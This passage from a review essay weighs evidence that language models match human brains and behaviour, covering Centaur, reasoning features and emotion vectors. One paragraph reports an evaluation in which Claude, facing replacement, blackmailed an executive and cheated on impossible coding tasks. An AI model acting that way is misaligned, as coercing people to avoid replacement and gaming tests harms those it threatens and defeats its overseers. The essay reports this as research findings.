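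The team scored Centaur by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice participants actually made, so lower is better. On participants left out of the training, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and existing cognitive models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments it had not trained on, including one with a new cover story and one on logical reasoning.

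Binz's team then tested whether training on choices had improved the model's match to brain activity. In the *two-step task*, people make one choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. The task shows whether someone plans ahead or repeats whatever was rewarded last time. The team had fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices. At every layer tested, Centaur's vectors predicted activity across the brain better than Llama's.

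This improvement is real, but it may have a simple cause. Brain activity in such a task depends on which button a person presses and whether a reward follows. The transcript contains the earlier choices and rewards, and training on 10 million choices would lead a model to represent that information strongly. The match to brain activity could then improve even if Centaur and people reached their choices quite differently.

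A second test used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, a task unrelated to Centaur's extra training. Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's when the team pooled all the layers (p = 0.045), but no single layer showed a significant difference. The layers are far from independent tests because they come from the same two models and were compared with scans of the same five people. Binz and colleagues ran this analysis mainly to check that the extra training had not damaged the existing match with brain activity. The result is good enough for that purpose, but it is very weak evidence that learning to predict choices makes a model represent language more as the brain does.

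Critics have mostly challenged the behavioural evidence. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it still did so on two. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

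Their experiment shows that a high score on these tasks doesn't require understanding the instructions, but not that Centaur ignores them, since its predictions were significantly worse under every alteration. The order to answer J is also an odd test, because the transcript shows a participant who keeps disobeying it, and a model trained to predict participants should disregard it too.

Acting on its own is harder for a model than predicting the next choice from a real person's record, because the record already contains human behaviour. Binz's team had Centaur act on its own in three tasks, and its results resembled people's. In the two-step task, some simulated participants planned ahead and others didn't, in similar proportions to real ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning these results seem to reveal.

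Centaur clearly failed on other tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not been trained on. In this test, people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the task. When it played by itself, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed.

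Another objection would remain however much Centaur's scores improved. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and would probably do as well on any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, completing stories about experiments, though it accepts that Centaur may get better at this.

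Binz's team reported that Centaur predicts people much better than it predicts artificial agents (64% against 35% accuracy in a set of economic games). But we would expect that difference from a model trained only on people, so it doesn't answer the objection. Their better defence is that Centaur can help researchers find mechanisms. In one experiment on choosing between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple proposed strategy did not. They then revised the strategy to cover those cases, which produced a readable rule that fitted the data as well as Centaur did. They also describe a unified theory of cognition as the next step, not as something Centaur already provides. On that reading, Centaur predicts many choices well and modestly matches brain data in one task, but it has not been shown to arrive at its answers the way people do.

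### Ordinary reasons for disagreement

Most of these studies took brain and behavioural evidence from different people doing different tasks. In the behavioural data, readers pressed a button when they were ready for the next word. The Harry Potter readers in the scanner saw a new word every half-second, so they could not slow down at a hard one. The pace of reading could therefore affect whether a model predicts both groups well, one of them or neither.

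The two measures also have different noise ceilings. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.6 with the noise-free human response on both measures. With Pereira2018's ceiling of 0.32, its brain score will be 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19. If the similarity ratings are as reliable as those in the role-swap study, which had a ceiling of 0.98, its behavioural score will be 0.59. Dividing each score by its ceiling removes this difference only if the ceilings are accurate, and some of the larger models that Aw's team tested scored above the team's ceiling.

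Brain recordings also pick up earlier stages of processing that never reach a judgment. So a model's final output may resemble people's ratings even though its middle layers don't resemble those earlier stages, or the other way round.

Finally, a single score can hide changes that cancel out. Sourati and colleagues made versions of three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each specialised in one of six areas, such as numbers, space or social life, either by further training or by adding an instruction to the prompt. In all 18 combinations of model, method and fMRI dataset, the specialised versions tended to do best in the brain regions associated with their own area, and the effect was significant in 12. But the average score over the whole brain hardly changed. A study that reported only this average would have missed the effect of specialisation, even if the models' behaviour had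 changed a great deal.

### Comparing both in the same people

To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to record brain activity and behaviour at the same time, in the same people reading the same sentences. Volunteers could read at their own pace during an MEG recording while a camera tracked their eyes. Eye movements produce brain activity of their own, so the analysis would have to account for the timing and size of each movement, as well as word length, frequency and position.

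Researchers should take the brain and behavioural scores from the same layer of the same version of the model. They should choose that layer using separate data and hold out whole passages for testing. Each score also needs its own noise ceiling, which requires people to read at least some of the sentences twice.

The analysis should then test whether the brain score and the reading-time score improved by different amounts. A significant gain in the brain score and a non-significant gain in the reading-time score don't prove that the gains differ. If instruction tuning raises the brain score from 50% to 55% of its ceiling and the reading-time score from 40% to 42%, the gains differ by 3 percentage points. The test should compare that difference with how much it varies across people and passages.

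Such data would also show whether a model's match to brain activity is related to its match to behaviour. Researchers could use half of the passages to find the directions in the model's vectors that best predict a person's brain activity, remove those directions, and see whether the model becomes worse at predicting the same person's reading times on the other half. The recordings used to test Centaur already allow a simpler check, because the 94 people in the scanner were making choices. If the brain match improved because Centaur learned to predict choices, the improvement should be largest in the people whose choices it predicts best.

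## Features inside language models that are named after human concepts

Most of the comparisons so far tested whether a model's vectors could predict data from people. Interpretability researchers often start instead from a pattern inside a model and give it a human label such as "reasoning" or "fear". Like brain scores, these labels need to be checked against simpler explanations. Features labelled "reasoning" have done badly in such checks because many respond to phrases common in written reasoning. Emotion vectors have done better, although the vocabulary of emotional texts accounts for part of their match with human ratings.

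### How a pattern gets its label

To find a "fear" pattern, a researcher might collect 100 stories about frightened people and 100 about people in other moods, run them through a model, and average the vectors from one layer for each set. If the vectors had only two numbers, the averages might be (5, 2) for the frightened characters and (1, 2) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), which is a direction in the model's vector space. Only the first number affects a text's score along this direction, so a new text with the vector (6, 3) scores high for fear and one with (0, 7) scores zero.

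The researcher then searches a large collection of other texts for the passages that score highest. If most of them describe frightened people, "fear" looks like a reasonable label. Finally, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it writes, which is called *steering*, and checks whether the text becomes more fearful.

A direction found by contrasting two sets of texts reflects every difference between them. If more of the frightening stories take place at night, the direction will partly track darkness. The passages that score highest on it may not reveal this, because many frightening passages elsewhere also take place at night.

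A contrast also yields only one direction for each pair of text sets that a researcher thinks of. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the vectors from one layer of a model, yields thousands of directions at once. It approximates each vector x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

The directions d₁, d₂, … stay the same for every text, while the weights f₁, f₂, … change from token to token. Training favours an accurate sum but penalises a large total weight, so only a few weights are above zero on any one token. Each direction, together with its weight, is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. The features come without labels, so researchers label them by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, or by finding features that are more active on one set of texts than on another.

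### Testing "reasoning" features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features they had selected by comparing activity on ordinary web text with activity on written reasoning. The reasoning text was either worked solutions to mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features whose activity differed most. The six models came from the Gemma and Llama families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters.

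The team set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, which the selection already ensured. It had to stay inactive on other text that merely contained phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it had to stay active when someone reworded the reasoning without changing its logic.

To test the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models or a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, 23 to 66 of the 100 features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. The average rise across features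 ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the combination. Switching from web text to real reasoning had raised the same kind of features by about 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, so inserting a few tokens had roughly as much effect as an entire passage of reasoning.

The team used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. Gemini proposed a pattern that each feature might detect, then wrote non-reasoning text that contained the pattern and paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided it. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activity above half of its maximum on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted if it kept the activity below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases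 such as "We are given".

This second test is hard to pass, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. Such a long search might also find odd exceptions for a feature whose label nobody disputes, such as one for French text. Running the same search on some undisputed features would show how much failing the test counts against a label. The token test is easier to interpret, and by itself removes much of the evidence for the label. Neither test shows that the models don't reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

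They also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top features. Some of the changes in accuracy were large, though their abstract describes them as minimal. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers altogether. Higher scores wouldn't have shown what the features represent either, because amplifying a feature that detected only the word "wait" might also raise accuracy. A model that writes "wait" more often may check its work more often.

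### Why sparsity favours a recurring cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. When a sparse autoencoder's directions are at right angles to one another, the penalty on the weights has a simple effect. If a vector extends a distance c along one of the directions, the best weight for that direction is

f = max(c − λ/2, 0)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the word "wait" recurs in many reasoning texts and always adds 1 along the same direction. The reasoning itself adds just as much to the vector, but it differs from text to text, so its contribution is spread over 100 directions with about 0.1 on each (the squares add up to 1). If λ/2 is 0.3, the feature for "wait" gets a weight of 0.7 and the other hundred get zero. The reasoning made up half of the signal, and the sparse autoencoder has discarded it.

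Ma and colleagues proved that, for a given penalty, the expected amount recovered from the varied part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The proof assumes that the directions are fixed in advance, but a real sparse autoencoder learns its directions and could learn one for a kind of reasoning step that recurs often enough. They rightly present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

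### Emotion vectors in Claude

Emotion allows a more direct comparison with people because psychologists have collected ratings of emotion words for decades. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and compared its average activity for each emotion with its average for all of them, a contrast like the one above. This gave them one vector per emotion without a sparse autoencoder. They also removed the directions along which the model's activity varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues.

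The researchers then looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differed most. The first ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which psychologists call *valence*. The second resembled *arousal*, the intensity of an emotion, which is low for "calm" and high for "furious". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that positions along these two directions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The ratings come from a 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian and cover 45 of the 171 words.

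In one of Anthropic's tests, a user told Claude that they had taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The number is frightening only as an amount of that drug, so the model must have combined the two. This is better evidence about meaning than the correlations with ratings are, although it comes from a single kind of scenario.

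The team also steered the model in an evaluation where Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate and steering with "calm" lowered it, and the two vectors had the same effects on cheating in impossible coding tasks. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

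Anthropic calls these representations "functional emotions" because they influence what the model does. It says that the findings don't show whether the model feels anything, and it doesn't claim that the model's mechanisms resemble the human brain's. It also reports that, unlike a lasting human mood, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own role when the story ends.

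### What the replications add

Hollowell repeated the analysis with the base version of Gemma 2 27B (2024), which has no instruction tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories, and the resulting vectors correlated with the 1977 ratings at 0.72 for valence (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80). The intervals are wide because only 45 words had ratings, so neither result differs reliably from Claude's. A model evidently doesn't need instruction tuning to develop this structure.

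The list of emotion words shapes the result in two ways. First, the list contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones, which explains why 93 of the 171 fall on the unpleasant side of Gemma's valence direction. Hollowell checked this against separate human ratings of 161 of the words. Those ratings predicted that 101 would fall on the unpleasant side, and only 88 did, so the result doesn't suggest that the model itself leans towards negative emotions. Second, the arousal direction depends on how many words the list contains. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation with arousal dropped to 0.43. Arousal also lined up stably with the second direction only in the later layers. For these reasons, Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

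The stories used to extract emotion vectors can also affect the results. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors from two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. The best valence correlations were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, though taking the best of 30 to 40 layers inflates both figures. Neither model's arousal correlation exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, but they reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma. The models were the same in both cases, so a weak match with arousal may be due more to the stories than to the model.

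Hollowell also found that a vector's top examples can be misleading. In 25 million tokens of ordinary text, 90 of the 171 vectors were most active on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit, which was part of a placeholder for someone's name. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. The passages around the emotion vectors' peaks usually suited the emotion, so a label based on whole passages is more trustworthy than one based on the single most active token.

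### Ratings of single words as a standard

Most of these studies compare models with people's ratings of isolated words. A model could reproduce such ratings without representing emotional situations as people do. Words for pleasant emotions tend to occur near words like "smile" and "party", and words for unpleasant ones near "tears" and "funeral". As the example of "cherry" and "strawberry" showed, counts of neighbouring words are enough to group similar words.

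Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, tested this explanation by repeating the analysis with Gemma's static word embeddings averaged over each story, which reflect the story's vocabulary but not its word order. Hollowell did the same for six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations with the 1977 ratings.

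| Source of the emotion vectors | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Base Gemma 2 27B, two-thirds of the way up | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Base Gemma 2 27B, static embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Six Gemma 2 models, two-thirds of the way up | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| Six Gemma 2 models, static embeddings | 0.48–0.51 | 0.12–0.18 |

In the 27-billion-parameter base model, vocabulary alone accounts for about 23% of the variation in valence ratings (the square of 0.48), compared with 52% for the later layer. The similarities among the 171 emotions were also largely in place before the first layer. For example, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the static embeddings and 0.99 later. A match in valence therefore partly reflects vocabulary. But the static embeddings barely track arousal, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it.

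That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the baseline tests only whether the second-largest direction among the static vectors follows arousal. Earlier studies that Hollowell cites recovered human emotion ratings from static embeddings using methods that could draw on any direction. The static vectors may therefore already contain information about arousal that the later layers only make more prominent. A fairer test would be to fit the same regression to both sets of vectors and compare their predictions for new words.

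In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) tested how well models' representations of emotions matched human ratings at each layer. They asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the comments that each model got right. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the model's vectors to tell the two apart, and treated emotions that were easy to separate as far apart. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer, then rotated and scaled it to fit a map of human valence and arousal ratings for 17 emotion words. The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

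These counts show that a relation exists in many layers, but they don't measure how close it is. The models named the right emotion for only 14–21% of the comments, so the maps rest on a minority of comments, many of which may contain giveaway words such as "thanks" or "love". The pattern across layers also depends on how distance is measured. When Choi and Weber used cosine similarity instead of classifiers, the fit was significant in all layers. The earliest layers have had little chance to combine words, so vocabulary could explain much of this match as well.

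Larger sets of ratings give more precise results but have the same weakness. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared model vectors for 44,728 single words with human ratings and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The paper attributes the lower correlation for arousal to the lack of context, because arousal depends on the situation. But the people who rated the words also saw them without context, so the lack of context can't be the whole explanation.

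In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to predict ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that were active on emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than features outside the emotion sets. Predictions also carried over from one language to the other, with some loss of accuracy, so spelling is unlikely to explain them. The results don't show that the models do better than static embeddings would, because the models received one word at a time, with no sentence to interpret.

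Comparing a model's valence scores with people's ratings of whole situations would be a stricter test, especially if the situations shared most of their words. "The doctor said the tumour had gone" and "the doctor said the tumour had grown" differ by one word, and neither "gone" nor "grown" has much emotional meaning by itself. If the model's scores separated such pairs as people's ratings do, emotional vocabulary could not explain the result.

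### What steering adds

A direction can correlate with human ratings even if the model never uses it. Researchers can help test whether the model uses it by steering, which means changing the model's activations along the direction and measuring the effect. Choi and Weber asked LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to write single sentences while they steered it along the direction between anger and joy. Three people who didn't know which way each sentence had been steered rated the sentences from 1 to 10. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.3 for pleasantness, and those steered towards anger averaged 1.1.

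The sentences steered towards anger were mostly gibberish. They scored 2.4 out of 10 for coherence, against 8.5 for the joyful ones, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. An angry person can still form sentences, so this isn't much like human anger. The experiment also didn't test the model without steering. A model asked for any sentence may well write a pleasant one, so it is unclear how much the steering contributed to the joyful sentences.

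Wu and colleagues got more natural results by steering with features for particular emotions. When they prompted Gemma 2 9B to respond to a moving painting and steered it towards anger, its response described the painting as an insult to anyone who understood creativity. Across 400 neutral cue words, a separate language model trained to classify emotions gave the models' sentences higher scores for the intended emotion when the steering was stronger.

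Such effects are good evidence that later layers treat a direction roughly as its label suggests. But any large change to a model's activity can alter its output, so the effect may not be specific to that direction. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, therefore compared emotion directions with random ones in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters). They removed the emotion directions while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. This changed the models' own processing, unlike the removal of letter counts described earlier. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, adjusting the removals so that both kinds changed the activity by about the same amount.

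Removing the emotion directions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and the larger model's by 1.1 points more. On film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not significant after correction for the number of tests. Yet a simple classifier using only the eight emotion scores judged about 90% of the tweets correctly. The directions therefore contain much information about sentiment, but the models seem to depend on them only slightly. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism".

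The comparison between "desperate" and "calm" in Claude is stronger evidence, because the two vectors changed behaviour in opposite directions. In some runs, steering with "desperate" also increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so the vector does more than add emotional words. But the training data of a model trained on human writing includes many stories in which desperate people cheat and threaten others. The model could have learned what usually follows desperation in a story without having anything like the process that leads a desperate person to cheat.

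## Whether a match can show shared mechanism or shared meaning

Brain scores leave the same doubt about process as the steering experiments with Claude. A model's vectors may predict activity in the language network even if the model works quite differently from the brain. Even if the two work alike in some way, the similarity may have little to do with meaning.

Popular accounts of brain scores often depend on an argument like this:

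1. A language model's vectors predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same sentences.
2. The best explanation is that the model and the brain carry out the same computation.
3. In the brain, that computation is what represents the meaning of the sentences.
4. Therefore, the model represents meaning as the brain does.

The third step usually goes unstated. Few researchers would defend the whole argument, but all of it is needed to conclude from a brain score that language models interpret language as people do. The first step is true of many models, although sentence position, length and single words account for much of the score. The second and third steps are much harder to establish.

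### From prediction to shared computation

A model that computes the way the brain does should predict brain activity, but a model that computes differently might do so too. A wristwatch, for example, can predict where the shadow on a sundial will fall, although the two work by different mechanisms. Treating successful prediction as proof of a shared mechanism is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*, and Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that research comparing neural networks with brains often makes this mistake.

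The second step avoids the fallacy by claiming only that shared computation is the best explanation. A match can make that explanation more probable without proving it. How much more depends on how likely the match would have been anyway:

odds after the match = odds before × p(match | same computation) / p(match | different computation)

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the computations are the same and expects a match 90% of the time if they are. If different computations would also produce a match 60% of the time, finding a match raises the probability of shared computation only from 50% to 60%. If they would produce one 9% of the time, the probability rises to 91%.

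Different computations seem quite likely to produce a match on an ordinary brain score, since even untrained networks and static word embeddings do. Stricter tests make an accidental match less likely. In vision research, *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that networks with practically the same score in one brain region differed sharply once the comparison included the pattern of matches across regions. The paper argues that the usual scores may be enough to choose a model for predicting the brain, but that claims that the model and the brain use similar algorithms need stronger evidence.

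A model could contain the same information as the brain but form it in a different order, so a match in order is stronger evidence about the steps involved than a single match score. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 language models with the brain signals of people listening to 10 hours of an audiobook. The models' first layers best matched early brain responses, and their deeper layers best matched later ones. But the order was similar in transformers and recurrent networks, which handle context very differently, so it can't show which of the two mechanisms, if either, is like the brain's. Any system that starts with single words and gradually adds context might produce the same order.

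### Marr's three levels

"The same computation" can also mean several things, which Marr's three levels help to separate. The *computational* level is what a system computes, the *algorithmic* level is how it does so, and the *implementation* level is what the system is made of. The algorithmic level includes both the system's steps and the way it represents its inputs and outputs.

*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) illustrates the gap between the first two levels with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program works forwards, keeping the last two numbers, and reaches the 20th number, 6,765, after 18 additions. Another works backwards. To find the 20th number, it finds the 19th and the 18th separately, then treats each of those in the same way, which takes 6,764 additions in total. The programs solve the same problem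 and always give the same answer, so comparing their answers could not tell them apart. Comparing their running times could, because the second program slows down much more for later numbers in the sequence.

Brain scores are better evidence of shared mechanism than a comparison of answers, because they use the model's internal states. But they mostly show what information is present at a given point, not which operation produced it. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a model captures information relevant to the brain's language processing, such as how predictable a word is or how it fits its context. Marr's algorithmic level includes both representations and the operations on them, and a high score is evidence about the representations.

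### The case for a shared code

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) makes the most developed case for a deeper resemblance. A *population code* represents something by a pattern of activity across many neurons, none of which represents it alone. The paper argues that language models and the brain both represent language this way, and that both learn the code from statistical patterns in the language they encounter.

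Traditional linguistics describes sound, grammar and meaning with separate sets of rules. Nastase and colleagues think that the brain, like a language model, represents all three in one high-dimensional space. They point out that ordinary choices of wording depend on several levels of language at once. Whether someone says "gave her the book" or "gave the book to her" depends on the verb, the length of each phrase, whether the recipient is a person or a library, and what the conversation is already about.

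Several kinds of brain evidence fit this view. Single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features. Grammar affects activity throughout the language network, in the same areas that respond to word meaning. Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes to record brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation, then tried to predict it from three sets of vectors taken from Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Vectors for raw sound best predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and articulation, while vectors for words in context best predicted activity in higher language areas. All three sets predicted brain activity much better than labels such as phonemes (the basic speech sounds of a language) and parts of speech did.

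That last comparison is weaker evidence against rules than it seems. A set of phoneme labels has a few dozen entries, whereas a Whisper vector has hundreds of numbers, which also reflect timing, loudness and neighbouring words. The vectors could do better because they contain more information of every kind, even if the brain also uses phonemes.

Nastase and colleagues write that an encoding model shows only that a language model captures some features that brain activity also encodes, and that it does not by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm. They also list large differences between language models and brains. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, have exact access to thousands of earlier words, and can't act on the world to see what happens. They defend the narrower claim that both systems have arrived at a similar *format*, a distributed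 population code, as a solution to the same learning problem.

The narrower claim is plausible, but a shared code doesn't explain how people understand a sentence unless we also know what the system does with it. According to the paper, population codes are found almost everywhere in the brain, including in areas that control vision and movement, so sharing one is not specific to language. Systems with the same format can also do very different things. Averaged word vectors, for example, are distributed patterns in a high-dimensional space too, but they can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

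Nastase and colleagues write that the geometry of a model's vectors is "remarkably well-aligned" with the geometry of brain activity. Part of their evidence is that a linear encoding model can predict the brain's response to words it was not fitted on. But Paris and Finn found that an encoding model can get its full score from a few directions in the vector space, so it can predict well even if the two geometries are very different along the other directions.

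### Murphy's reply

Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, accepts much of this case, including its rejection of the idea that each part of language has its own separate area of the brain. But Murphy argues that a match can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but can't identify a mechanism by itself.

For example, if vectors from a text model predict a brain area's activity even after thorough controls for sound, the area probably doesn't process only the sounds of speech. This narrows the possible mechanisms, but the same vectors could predict the area's activity whether it stores word meanings, combines words into phrases or predicts the next word.

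Murphy also finds a tension within the paper, which cautions that a match doesn't establish a shared algorithm. Yet it concludes that the success of language models is rooted in "the same computational principles that govern biological brains", and calls the result a "fully mechanistic model". The second phrase is ambiguous. A language model is fully mechanistic in the sense that engineers can inspect every weight and trace every multiplication. But it is a mechanistic model *of the brain* only if its steps also correspond to steps in the brain, which, by the paper's own caveat, an encoding model can't show.

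Nastase and colleagues warn against concluding that grammatical relations drive a language model's behaviour just because researchers can decode them from the model. Their own warning is a good argument for Murphy's side, because by the same reasoning, predicting brain activity from a model's vectors doesn't show that the brain uses the model's operations.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Open reviews*, Nastase agrees that it is hard to tell from prediction alone how particular qualities of a model relate to brain activity, and points to studies that compare carefully chosen models. If several models differ only in whether they have a certain operation, and only those with it predict brain activity well, the case for that operation becomes much stronger. Murphy's argument applies to a match "by itself", so it doesn't rule out this kind of evidence.

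### Language models as model systems

Even a system that works differently from the brain might be worth studying. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take roughly this position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries and a response. They see language models as "model systems", somewhat like mice in medicine, and as proof that a system can learn grammar gradually from use. They reject both the view that the models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that the models make linguistic theory obsolete.

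Their evidence for the second role is mostly behavioural. Grammar is only one influence on the probability that a model gives a sentence. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in grammar. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gives the correct verb form the higher probability in nearly all the sentences of this type that Futrell and Mahowald report. This shows that a network can learn such a pattern from text without built-in rules of grammar. The conclusion doesn't require the network to resemble a brain, so objections to brain scores don't affect it.

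Resnik's commentary addresses the other role. On Resnik's definition, a model's parts and the relations between them must correspond to those of the thing it models. Language models fall short of this in different ways at each of Marr's levels.

Resnik says that, at the implementation level, engineers largely gave up on imitating biology and built whatever performed best. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their response to 25 commentators, Futrell and Mahowald agree that the differences are important. But they argue that different designs can arrive at similar representations, as image-recognition networks and the visual system seem to have done, and that parts of the transformer resemble existing theories of working memory more than one might have expected.

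The main disagreement is about the algorithmic level. Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar mechanisms, because a hard problem has few good solutions. Resnik offers counterexamples. For instance, sharks find prey by detecting electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Resnik also argues that language is several distinct problems, so there may be many ways to solve it. Medical researchers choose model animals because they already know that the relevant mechanism is shared. They use ferrets to study influenza because ferret lungs work like human ones, and mice to study tumours because mice share cancer-related genes with people. With language models, researchers are still trying to establish whether the mechanism is shared.

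Resnik then imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms inside. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would learn a great deal whatever they found. If scientists who were dolphins came across sharks with easily probed brains, they would discover that catching prey doesn't require echolocation, and would have to rethink what it does require.

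This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't answer Resnik's objection. The dolphins in this story learn from the shark because it works differently, so the shark is a useful comparison but not a model of a dolphin in Resnik's sense. Futrell and Mahowald also accept that convergence may be possible but not have happened, and disagree with Resnik mainly about how likely it is. They think psychologists have exaggerated how far language divides into separate problems, and cite evidence that people process sound, grammar and meaning together.

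At the computational level, Resnik doubts that one elegant principle, such as predicting the next word, explains human language. Evolution tends to patch together existing parts, so a theory at this level would still have to be linked to what specialised brain areas do in real time. Futrell and Mahowald see this as the same worry raised at the algorithmic level. Two other commentators, Nair and Phillips, make a similar point about surprisal. A language model can estimate how hard each word will be to read, but psychologists also want to know what the reader's mind does at each step.

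Resnik is happy to use language models as tools for such estimates, so much of the disagreement over "model systems" is about whether the term implies a shared mechanism. Both sides would support most of the same experiments.

### Similarity, composition, inference and reference

Suppose researchers showed that a model and the language network share a computation. The third step of the argument is that this computation represents meaning. Whether it does depends on what "meaning" refers to.

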